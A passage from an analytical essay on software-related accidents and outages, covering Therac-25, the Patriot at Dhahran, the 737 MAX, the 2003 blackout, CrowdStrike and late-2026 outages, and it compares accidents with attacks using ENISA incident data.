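The Therac-20, which shared some of the Therac-25's software, provides the clearest evidence that the missing interlocks mattered. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 blew fuses as often as three times a week whenever new students started using it, then ran for months without trouble. The physicist Frank Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the same error that had killed the patients in Tyler. On the Therac-20 the error was only a nuisance, because protective circuits kept the beam off. Such circuits respond to the state of the beam regardless of why a command was given, so they would also protect a patient from an intruder who could change only the software.

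### AECL's response to the early reports

AECL had several chances to find the problem before the deaths in Tyler. After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam. Its engineers replied three days later that it could not. In July a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads while the display showed "no dose" and the operator tried the treatment five times.

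AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton fault. It suspected a small switch that reported the turntable's position, redesigned that part of the machine, and announced that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. But it also told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause. When a patient at Yakima developed strange striped burns that December, the staff discounted a machine fault, partly because of AECL's safety claim. AECL sent them two pages of technical reasons why an overdose was impossible and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. According to Hager, AECL staff told him in March 1986 that they knew of no overdoses, although the company had investigated the Hamilton overdose eight months earlier.

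In September 1985, a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent check on the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one that November. In February 1987, after the second Yakima overdose, AECL announced that it would add one. Its quality assurance manager said that changes AECL had planned after the Tyler accidents, but had not yet installed, would have prevented that overdose. The American and Canadian regulators then had hospitals stop routine use of the machine until August. An FDA official later wrote that the agency could not be certain all the dangerous software errors were gone, but was confident that the new hardware and software safeguards would prevent catastrophic results.

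Leveson and Turner could identify the software error behind only three of the six overdoses, the two at Tyler and the second at Yakima. Nobody can now determine which errors caused the other three. Leveson and Turner also had to infer most of what they wrote about AECL's methods. They knew that one person wrote the software over several years and left AECL in 1986, but the company's staff could not tell the lawyers in one lawsuit anything about the programmer's training.

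### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot missile battery defending the air base there did not engage the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

After a Patriot's radar detects a possible missile, the computer predicts where the missile will appear next and looks only in that area, called the range gate. It bases the prediction on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. If the missile appears inside the gate, the system keeps tracking it. The system filters out everything outside the gate, including the missile if the gate is in the wrong place.

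The computer counted the time since it was switched on in tenths of a second, as a whole number. To use that number in a prediction, it had to convert it to seconds by multiplying by one tenth. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer could keep only 24 bits of it, and the part it cut off came to about 0.000000095 seconds for every tick of the clock. The battery had been running for over 100 hours, so the error built up as follows:

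- 100 hours contain 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks.
- 3,600,000 ticks × 0.000000095 seconds is about 0.34 seconds.
- A Scud flying at 3,750 miles an hour covers about 1,676 metres a second, so in 0.34 seconds it travels more than 500 metres.

GAO published a slightly larger shift, which implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Effect |
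|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | Target off centre, tracking less reliable |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | Target about to leave the gate |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | Target far outside the gate |

The same error would have done little harm in the Patriot's original role. The Army first designed it to shoot down aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour, and to stay at each site for only a few hours. Even after eight hours, the clock error would have misplaced such a target by only about 18 metres. In Saudi Arabia, the targets flew two and a half times as fast and the batteries stayed in one place.

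The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials thought other users did not run their systems for so long, but they corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February. They did not calculate how long an uncorrected battery could run before it became ineffective. The shift grew in proportion to time, so it would reach 50% after twenty hours, and the system would then lose its target. On 21 February the Army warned users about "very long run times" but did not give a number of hours. Crews could have removed the error by restarting the computer every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because the Army needed time to arrange wartime transport.

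The Israeli data came from recorders that Israeli commanders had attached to their Patriots. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared one might shut the system down.

GAO checked the Army's explanation against the program and its machine instructions, so the reason the battery did not fire is well established. That does not prove that a Patriot would have destroyed the Scud. The computer failure was an accident, but the 28 people died in a deliberate missile attack by Iraq, so anyone counting deaths from computing accidents has to decide whether to include them.

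### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed all 346 people on board, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *'A Gap'*. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, reconstructed the Lion Air accident in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019).

Boeing fitted the MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s had, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. Boeing wanted it to feel enough like the older model that pilots would not need simulator training, and the rules did not allow the controls to become lighter as an aircraft approached a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail,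 to push the nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too large.

The aircraft had two sensors to measure that angle, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. A day before the Lion Air crash, engineers in Bali replaced the left sensor with one that read about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair company had miscalibrated it. KNKT could not confirm that the engineers had tested it properly, and found that photographs they supplied as proof showed a different aircraft. After the pilots retracted the flaps on the accident flight, MCAS responded to the false reading as designed and pushed the nose down. The pilots could stop it with the electric trim switches, which also move the stabiliser, but it could start again five seconds after they released them.

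In Boeing's original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees each time. Flight tests showed that it needed to move the stabiliser further at low speeds, and in 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations were enough to take it to the end of its travel.

Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and kept that rating after raising the limit. A hazardous rating would have required two detailed analyses that a major rating did not. One was a fault tree analysis, which starts from a dangerous event and works back to the failures that could cause it. The other was a failure modes and effects analysis, which examines what would happen if each part failed. KNKT thought this second analysis could have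 revealed the danger of relying on one sensor. Boeing also tested the hazard in a simulator, but its pilots never experienced the full 2.5-degree movement or a series of activations. The tests also did not include a false sensor reading, which would have set off other warnings.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots and what it left out

The "major" rating depended on how pilots would react. Boeing followed guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and assumed that they would respond correctly within three seconds. It expected them to pull back on the control column and then use the trim switches so that they no longer had to keep pulling.

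On the accident flight the captain pulled back on the control column in less than two seconds. Using the trim switches was the most important part of the response, but he did not do so until MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for ten seconds. The second time MCAS activated, he took eight. The false reading had also triggered warnings about airspeed and altitude, and a stall alarm shook his control column throughout the flight. He kept the aircraft under control for some time by trimming repeatedly. He then handed over to the first officer, who trimmed too little, and the force needed on the column rose above 100 pounds, more than the 75 pounds the regulations allow.

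A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the previous evening. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit warned them that the aircraft was diving. They switched off the electric trim after 12 activations in 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and landed safely. The captain afterwards reported the airspeed and altitude faults but not the stall alarm or the use of the cut-off switches, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew received the information they most needed.

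In discussions that began in March 2016, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the flight manual and the list of differences from older 737s, arguing that it worked automatically and that existing procedures would deal with a fault. The FAA agreed. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the larger stabiliser movement and updated one description of the system, but did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment. KNKT concluded that the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about the change.

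KNKT found that reliance on one sensor "met all certification requirements" under the assumptions Boeing had made. A software defect elsewhere in the aircraft kept an alert from working as Boeing intended. The alert should have warned the pilots when the two sensors disagreed, and its failure also made the sensor fault harder for mechanics to find.

The US National Transportation Safety Board considered both Boeing 737 MAX crashes in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the assumptions behind the aircraft's certification and the experience of crews who faced many alarms at once. The report does not analyse the pilots' actions, so it does not fully explain either crash.

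### Coding error, numerical drift and wrong requirement

Different flaws call for different checks. A careful review of the Therac-25's code could have found the one-byte counter without any knowledge of medicine. The Patriot's arithmetic was adequate for short runs, so a test had to last many hours to reveal the problem. The Army ran an endurance test after the war. Testing MCAS against its specification would have found nothing wrong, so someone had to question the specification itself, particularly whether ordinary pilots would do what it required of them.

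Leveson and Turner thought coding errors like the Therac-25's were unusual. They believed most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as an overlooked situation, but gave no count to support this.

All three systems had also changed after people gained confidence in them. The Therac-20's software had seemed safe because hardware caught its errors, and AECL reused parts of it in a machine without that hardware. The Army later used the Patriot against faster targets and for longer periods. Boeing quadrupled the movement that MCAS could command but still relied partly on its earlier assessment. Leveson and Turner concluded that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs, so a program's good record in one machine does not guarantee its safety in another.

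Perrow would probably have classed all three accidents as avoidable, but his argument about complexity helps explain why the mistakes were hard to see. The Tyler operator's display showed an underdose, and the Lion Air crew faced several alarms with one hidden cause.

### The value and limits of accident investigations

An investigation can establish how an accident happened, especially when the record includes a similar case that ended differently. The Therac-20 had the same error as the Therac-25 but kept its interlocks, and nobody was hurt. The Lion Air aircraft that crashed had flown safely with the same faulty sensor on an earlier flight, when its crew used the cut-off switches. These comparisons are better evidence of which factors mattered than a list of everything that went wrong, although the two Lion Air flights also differed in other ways, such as the third pilot on the earlier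 one.

Investigators also need good records. KNKT could time the captain's reactions to the second because the aircraft carried a flight data recorder. The Therac-25 kept no such log, and Leveson and Turner point out that without one, investigators can always blame a passing hardware fault for a software error, as AECL did after the Hamilton overdose. Without a log, it would be equally hard to tell whether someone had tampered with a machine.

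Like Neumann's catalogue, such investigations cannot show how common accidents are or how they compare in number with attacks. People investigate cases that were serious and for which they can get evidence. Leveson and Turner could study the Therac-25 partly because regulators and courts held documents about it, and they noted that companies usually hide such details because they fear lawsuits or lost business. When the overdoses happened, American rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. GAO later found that the FDA knew of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

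Investigations are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to predict than it was once it is known. KNKT wrote that Boeing "should have foreseen" sensor failures, because the stall alarm had gone off around take-off 25 times in 17 years on 737s, mostly because of faults in these sensors. But those aircraft had flown more than 240 million hours, so the alarm had gone off about once in ten million hours. That is close to the failure rate KNKT said a sensor would need to meet if an error could be hazardous. Before the crash, an engineer could reasonably have concluded from these figures that such failures were very rare. The stronger criticism is that Boeing did not examine what MCAS would do when one occurred.

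KNKT's method also makes it easy to find causes after an accident, because a contributing factor is anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. KNKT lists nine. Some of these, such as an incomplete maintenance log, may be present on many flights that land safely, and investigating one crash cannot show how many.

Warnings written before the outcome are less open to this bias. They make a strong case against AECL, because a consultant and a regulator had both asked for an independent turntable check more than a year before the last overdose. The Army's record is more mixed. It released a correction within five days of receiving the Israeli data, but it could also have used the data to tell crews to restart their computers well before they reached twenty hours of continuous running.

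## Outages that spread across networks

Computers that share software or take over one another's work can fail together, unlike the Therac-25 machines, which injured patients one at a time because each worked alone. An update may carry the same defect to all the computers at once. A computer that stops may also pass its load to others and overload them in turn, which engineers call a cascading failure.

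### The alarm failure behind the 2003 blackout

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in Ontario and the north-eastern and midwestern United States lost electricity. The Canadian and US governments set up a task force, whose *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traced the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio.

A power line that carries a heavy load heats up and sags. If it touches a tree, protective equipment disconnects it, and its current moves to other lines, which then heat up and sag as well. Operators can interrupt this sequence only if they know that a line has been disconnected. They can then change which power stations run or, as a last resort, cut off some customers.

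FirstEnergy's operators relied on a program that raised an alarm when readings from the grid changed. The program stopped working soon after 14:14, and engineers needed about eight weeks to find out why. *Tracking the Blackout Bug* (Poulsen, 2004) describes the cause as a race condition, the same kind of timing error as in the Therac-25. Two parts of the software were supposed to take turns writing to a shared block of data. A coding mistake let both write at once if their requests came within milliseconds of each other, and the corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The software had run for more than three million hours across its sites without this happening.

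| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility phones about a line that briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators have no alarm for it |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
| 15:05 to 15:41 | Three major lines touch trees and disconnect |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that something is seriously wrong |
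| 16:06 | The loss of a fourth major line starts a cascade that nobody can control |
| 16:13 | The cascade ends, with more than 500 generating units shut down |

The control room operators could not tell a stalled alarm program from a quiet grid, and no separate check would have told them that the program had stopped. Their screens still showed readings, though far more slowly once the servers had failed. The backup server could not help because the automatic transfer moved the stalled program and its backlog across intact. The computer staff received automatic messages that the servers were down and restarted the main one at 15:08, but did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again. The operators realised what had happened mainly because people outside kept phoning to report lost lines.

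The regional coordinator was supposed to notice dangers that a single utility missed, but that day an analyst there switched off the automatic runs of a monitoring tool to correct an error and then forgot to switch them back on.

The first three lines were carrying only 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated load when they failed, and the task force blamed FirstEnergy for letting trees grow too close to them. The software error did not bring down any of the lines, but the alarm failure left operators without time to respond. The task force estimated that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have prevented the wider blackout. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated about 90 deaths above the normal number in New York City alone.

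A computer worm called Blaster was spreading across the internet that week. The task force looked for a connection but found no evidence that the worm or any attacker had contributed to the blackout. But someone who wanted to cause a blackout would have good reason to silence the alarms first, so the case illustrates Neumann's point about accidents that a person could have caused on purpose.

### CrowdStrike's faulty file

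CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024, the company sent Falcon's Windows users a faulty configuration file that crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, and the losses totaled billions of dollars. CrowdStrike explained the failure in a root cause analysis that August.

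The company updated Falcon's main program, the sensor, fairly rarely, but it sent out the files that specified what the sensor should look for much more often. In February 2024 it gave the sensor a new way to detect attacks that misuse a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 fields, but the code that fed it supplied only 20 values.

The mismatch did no harm for more than four months. In every test, and in the first files CrowdStrike released, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never had to read a 21st value. On 19 July, one of the new rules required a specific match in that field. The sensor looked for the 21st entry in a list of 20 and read the memory past the end of the list, an error called an out-of-bounds read. It then treated what it found as a memory address and tried to read from it, but the address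 was invalid.

When an ordinary program makes an out-of-bounds read, only that program crashes. Falcon's sensor ran partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it could start early and was harder for an attacker to switch off. When code in the kernel makes such a read, Windows halts the whole computer. Many machines crashed again at every restart because the sensor loaded the same file, so technicians had to delete it by hand. Microsoft examined the crash records and confirmed the out-of-bounds read that CrowdStrike had reported.

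CrowdStrike's analysis found that several checks were missing. The company had not compared the number of fields with the number of values when it built the sensor, and the sensor did not check the length of the list before reading from it. An automatic checker approved the file because it was written on the mistaken assumption that the sensor would receive 21 values. The four earlier files of this type had worked, which made the company too confident in the fifth.

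So many machines failed together because CrowdStrike sent the file to all of them at once. CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Neither precaution applied to the detection files, which had to reach customers quickly to be useful against new attacks. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. It has since released such files in stages, and researchers have studied the effect of staged releases in other systems too.

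### How Microsoft 365 lost most of its gateway servers

On 12 November 2026 most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, lost access to their mailboxes for almost a day. Microsoft published a preliminary explanation three days later and a final one on 20 November. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) reported the preliminary explanation in detail.

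Connections to Exchange Online pass through a layer of gateway servers. In July Microsoft changed the Windows software on these servers to fix an earlier problem and introduced a defect. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed because two tasks did not take turns with shared data. On Microsoft's servers, tasks did take turns, but under heavy load they waited so long that they used up the machine's processing power and memory. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the problem was worse on newer machines, which have more processor cores, but that Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores. The company released the change gradually over several weeks and saw nothing wrong. A staged rollout might have caught CrowdStrike's error on the first few machines, but it could not reveal a defect that appeared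 only under conditions that had not yet occurred.

Those conditions occurred together in November. About 15 hours before the outage, a problem with Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, led the system to move Teams traffic onto the gateway that also served Exchange Online. This routine precaution raised the load, and a few servers began to fail. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service, and American offices then reached their busiest hours.

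When a server stopped responding, Microsoft's software correctly sent its traffic to healthy ones. If the total load stays the same and spreads evenly, losing 14% of the servers gives each of the others about 16% more work (1 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.16), and losing half doubles each one's load. The extra load set off the same defect on the remaining servers, and within two hours more than 80% of them had stopped responding. Microsoft divides its equipment into separate units so that a failure in one region stays there, but another fault, which the preliminary report did not explain, prevented this from working.

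Engineers received an alert at about 16:20 UTC. It took them until about 19:20 to establish that the servers were overloaded because so many others had failed, not because users were sending more traffic. Restarting servers helped little because waiting connections overloaded each one as soon as it came back. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) adds that Exchange Online was too large to move to Microsoft's other gateway.

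Engineers often end an outage by rolling back to the software version that ran before the latest change. Here the faulty change was months old, and Microsoft said its normal rollback tools could not reverse it quickly. Its engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour. They began installing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the first alert, and the disruption ended at 16:10.

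Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) changed one detail of the preliminary report, attributing the missing capacity to planned maintenance instead of an unrelated issue from the previous day. Microsoft also stated that the reduced capacity, the Teams traffic and the American peak were together within normal operating limits and would not have caused an outage without the defect. The company has an interest in showing that it ran the service properly, but its account also includes unflattering admissions about testing and the failed barriers.

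Perrow and Reason both help to explain this outage. A latent defect did no harm until the several defences against it all had gaps on the same day. Moving traffic to healthy servers protects users when one machine breaks, but here it spread the failure because every machine had the same flaw.

### The ground stop

The FAA halted departures across the United States at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, a day after the Microsoft outage began. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m. Konkel (2026), in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop*, reported more than 10,000 delayed flights.

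*FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (Halldale, 2026) describes a flood of data on the FAA's telecommunications network, with about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. The flood disrupted radar and radio links at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. Investigators found excess traffic at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, had been installing a new router at El Dorado. The network recovered when L3Harris blocked both sites. The FAA then disabled one function on the routers there and on about 60 similar ones.

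Attackers also use floods of connection attempts to disable networks, so no one could tell from the traffic alone whether the trouble was deliberate. The FAA said it had no indication of an attack but was still looking for the root cause. It blamed its old equipment and denied that its modernisation programme was responsible. Sources told CBS News that an update to the network had caused a reboot and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). The two accounts may describe the same event, since old equipment can fail when someone connects something new to it. The FAA also had a reason to stress the equipment's age, because it was arguing for money to replace it.

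About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began, and all landed safely. Some radar and radio links still worked, and the FAA could keep other aircraft on the ground, a safe option that the officers who faced false warnings of nuclear attack did not have. The delays cost money but did not endanger anyone.

### The bank and NSA outages

Customers of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had trouble with their accounts in the following week. On 17 November a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, went offline. United Airlines and Apple had outages in the same few days. Much less is public about these failures than about Microsoft's, and some claims about them are stronger than others.

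The firmest statements are brief ones from the organisations themselves. The NSA reported a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and said its most important systems still worked. Apple acknowledged outages after an internal update, according to Tucker and Toropin (2026) in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said there had been no cyberattack and no coordinated effort by another country, and told a congressional committee that nothing so far indicated the outages were related. He thought many organisations were repairing and upgrading old systems at about the same time. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reported that Clayton and other sources linked the NSA outage to fixes for flaws in PHP, a programming language used by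 much of the web.

Public evidence is weakest for the strongest claim, that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI overwhelmed systems at banks and the NSA. Three unnamed people told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had said this privately to members of Congress. Stanciuc (2026) repeated the report in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* but had not confirmed it. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner separately linked the NSA and bank outages to badly installed fixes. Neither the banks nor the NSA has published anything like Microsoft's explanation. After an outage, bank executives may also prefer to talk about the speed of AI rather than their bank's own testing.

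PHP's developers had issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October. If the NSA was installing those fixes, it had waited almost four weeks, which fits "scheduled routine maintenance" better than a rushed fix. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that the network seemed to be working again by 20 November.

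Rushed security fixes do not explain the week's two best-documented outages. Microsoft's faulty change was four months old and was released gradually over weeks, and Microsoft's reports do not describe it as a security fix. The FAA's trouble began with routers on an old network. Clayton's view that the outages were unrelated is compatible with a shared background cause, because banks and agencies that all hurry to repair their systems will have more failures even if no failure triggers another. But reporters also look harder for outages just after a big one, so a cluster in the news is poor evidence of a common cause. *NSA Down* (Skinner and Miller, 2026) also reports a deliberate attack on the day of the bank outages, in which hackers planted malicious code on websites that as many as 178 organisations used.

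### Why defending against attacks can cause accidents

CrowdStrike's failure is the clearest case of a defence against attacks causing an accident. The company wrote the file to detect attackers, ran it in the kernel partly so that attackers could not disable it, and sent it everywhere at once to give them less time. All three choices had sound security reasons, but they made the accident worse.

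A patch, which repairs a flaw in software already in use, involves a similar conflict. It changes a working system, and people test it less when they are in a hurry. It may also change parts that much other software depends on. AI tools have made flaws much quicker to find, and the number of patches has risen with them. Microsoft fixed a record of about 1,400 security flaws in its October 2026 update, up from about 170 a year earlier. In November it addressed more than 1,200, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to figures from the security company Qualys in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in repairing flaws that an Anthropic model had found.

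Installing more patches raises the risk of an outage even if each patch is no more dangerous than before. For example, if each patch has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a serious outage at a large bank, the chance of at least one such outage in a month is about 8% with 170 patches and about 50% with 1,400. The real figures will differ because Microsoft bundles many patches into one update and banks can test the bundle, but having less time to test each patch would raise the risk further.

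Organisations that delay installing security updates risk being attacked through flaws that the updates would fix. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows, and two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to lock computers around the world. The UK's National Audit Office, in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017), found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health service trusts and estimated that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. Installing the patch would have protected most of the computers involved.

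In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (2002), Beattie, Arnold and colleagues modelled how long to wait before installing a security patch. The risk from a bad patch falls with time, as other users discover its faults and the maker corrects them, while the risk of an attack rises as knowledge of the flaw spreads. Using data on past patches, they found that 10 and 30 days after release were good times to install one. The security firm Mandiant later found, in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), that the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw had fallen from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. An organisation that waits ten days for others to find the faults in a patch may now be waiting too long.

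Most flaws, however, never lead to a known attack. By mid-November 2026 researchers and companies had disclosed about 100,000 software flaws that year, and Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck counted 1,363 that attackers had used, or about 1.4%. If organisations could predict which flaws attackers would use, they could repair those at once and test the other patches properly. They can predict this only in part. Attackers may begin to use a flaw months after its disclosure, and some attacks go unnoticed. The share is also low partly because so many people install patches in time.

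Specialists disagree about how serious the side effects are. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, blamed poor implementation, since an AI tool may find a flaw without identifying what else the fix will break, and the person who approves the patch may not know either. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, told Forlini that such disruption was a necessary phase and expected it to decline as organisations repaired the underlying problems. He compared it to closing a bridge to mend a crack rather than letting the bridge collapse. That comparison works if an outage stays as limited as a closed bridge, but it is less reassuring for a patch that goes to every hospital in a country on the same night.

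Accidents can also weaken defences against attack. The November outage delayed a feature that removes malicious emails after delivery, according to a summary of Microsoft's final report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). Some users who clicked on a link also saw an option to skip the safety check. Microsoft did not report that anyone had exploited this, but an attacker prepared for such an outage would have had most of a day to do so.

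## Counts of accidents and attacks, and the losses from each

Investigations of single outages can show how a failure spreads, but counts are needed to test whether accidents are the most common cause of serious failures or have done the most harm. Few organisations record accidents and attacks together. One that does is ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. European phone and internet companies must report serious incidents to national regulators, whatever the cause, and ENISA has collected the regulators' summaries since 2012. It measures harm in user hours, the number of people affected multiplied by the hours an incident lasted.

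### Telecom incidents in Europe

Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins (2025), in *Telecom Security Incidents 2024*, sorted the year's 188 incidents by cause:

| Cause | Incidents | Share of incidents | User hours lost (millions) | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 113 | 60% | 548 | 32% |
| Human error | 35 | 19% | 402 | 23% |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 13% | 605 | 35% |
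| Malicious action | 15 | 8% | 184 | 11% |

The first three rows are all accidents, since nobody intends a flood or a failed switch. Together they make up 92% of the incidents and 89% of the lost user hours. But many of these events had little to do with software, and floods alone caused the loss of 318 million user hours. The malicious actions were mostly physical too. Arson caused the loss of 93 million user hours, cut cables 61 million and cable theft 30 million, so hacking accounted for almost none of the hours lost to malicious actions. Faulty software changes and updates caused the loss of 524 million, nearly three times as many as all the malicious actions.

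System failures caused more incidents than any other category in every year from 2012 to 2024. Of the 1,930 incidents in that period, system failures caused 65%, human error 20%, natural phenomena 10% and malicious actions 6%. Since 2020, the share caused by malicious actions has varied between 4% and 10%.

The hours lost vary much more from year to year. Malicious actions caused under 2% of them in 2020 and 2021, then about 4% in 2022, 5% in 2023 and 11% in 2024. The hours lost to malicious actions fell after 2022, but their share rose because the total fell faster, from 11,209 million user hours in 2022 to 1,743 million in 2024. *Telecom Security Incidents 2022* (Lule, 2024) attributes the high 2022 total to messaging services such as WhatsApp, which the record had only recently begun to include, and notes that most countries have also lowered the threshold for reporting.

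In 2021 system failures made up 59% of incidents but 7% of the user hours lost, while human error made up 23% of incidents and 91% of the hours. Malatras, Bafoutsou and colleagues (2022), in *Telecom Security Incidents 2021*, trace human error's large share of the hours to one outage of an internet communication service that affected the whole EU. Three countries reported it separately, in three different ways, so the total includes it three times. If we leave out the 4,442 million user hours that such services lost to human error, system failures account for 55% of the remaining hours and human error for 29%, so this one outage reversed the order of the two main causes. Both causes are accidents, so the outage hardly affects the balance between accidents and attacks.

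Portugal's telecom incidents in 2025 lasted slightly less time in total than those in 2024, but their effect on subscribers was 7.7 times as great. The Portugal Post's *Portugal's Internet and Phone Networks Caught in Power Grid Crisis* attributes almost all of the increase to the April blackout.

### The register for all sectors

ENISA also keeps a register that includes hospitals, banks, power companies and public offices. Here attacks are far more prominent:

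| Year | Malicious actions | System failures | User hours lost to malicious actions (millions) | User hours lost to system failures (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 256 | 645 | 12,966 | 11,419 |
| 2023 | 457 | 625 | 3,397 | 3,492 |
| 2024 | 466 | 753 | 805 | 619 |
| 2025 | 941 | 447 | 22 | 187 |
| 2026, to 18 June | 954 | 305 | 0.7 | 806 |

In 2022 and 2024, malicious actions were less common than system failures but caused more lost hours. In 2025 there were twice as many malicious actions as system failures, but they caused about a ninth as many lost hours. Malicious actions accounted for about half of all lost hours in 2022, a third in 2024 and 9% in 2025. System failures are only one kind of accident, so the table overstates accidents in some respects and understates them in others.

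A few events caused these swings. In 2022, twenty incidents in public administration led to 12 billion lost user hours, or more than a day for every person in the EU. Nearly all the hours lost in early 2026 were in banking.

Some entries must also be wrong. The register lists a combined length of 12 million hours for the 185 incidents of 2019, an average of more than seven years each.

Otmar Lendl of CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency response team, doubted in *Incident Reporting* (2026) that the reversal in 2025 was real. Lendl suggested that it probably had to do with NIS2, an EU law that widened the duty to report incidents and that member states are adopting at different times. Attacks make up a much higher share of voluntary reports from Austrian organisations than of mandatory ones. A small country that encourages reports of minor events could also outweigh several large ones in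 the totals. Lendl concluded that the published figures were not "fit for decision making". That criticism applies most strongly to the number of incidents, but a few very large and perhaps doubtful entries dominate the user hours.

### What the records leave out

How common attacks appear to be depends heavily on why the data were collected. *2024 Telecommunications Cyber Threat Overview* (Boutemeur, 2025) lists 30 attacks on telecom companies in 2024, gathered from public sources. The regulators' 188 incidents for the same sector and year included only 15 malicious actions, and most of those were fires, cut cables and thefts. The attackers in Boutemeur's data include espionage groups such as Salt Typhoon. A spy who copies call records wants the network to keep working, so a register of outages will usually miss the intrusion. Malatras and colleagues note that such a register also misses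 small frauds, such as a criminal taking over a customer's phone number.

Threat reports have the opposite bias, because their compilers look for attacks. ENISA's 2025 threat report covers nearly 4,900 incidents over twelve months. SecurityWeek's *Many Attacks Aimed at EU Targeted OT, Says Cybersecurity Agency* says they came from public reports, EU countries and members of an information-sharing programme. This total cannot show whether attacks are more common than accidents. Among attacks, too, the most common type is not always the most harmful. CADE's *ENISA report warns of rising cyber threats across europe* notes that 77% of the incidents were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic, but that the report named ransomware as the most damaging threat. Ransomware locks an organisation's data until it pays.

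Cyber incidents can also make up most of a national register. In Belgium, they accounted for 556 of the 635 incidents that organisations reported in 2025, according to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *More attacks, more reporting* (2026). Reports rose by nearly 70% in a year, and the centre thinks stricter reporting duties explain part of the rise.

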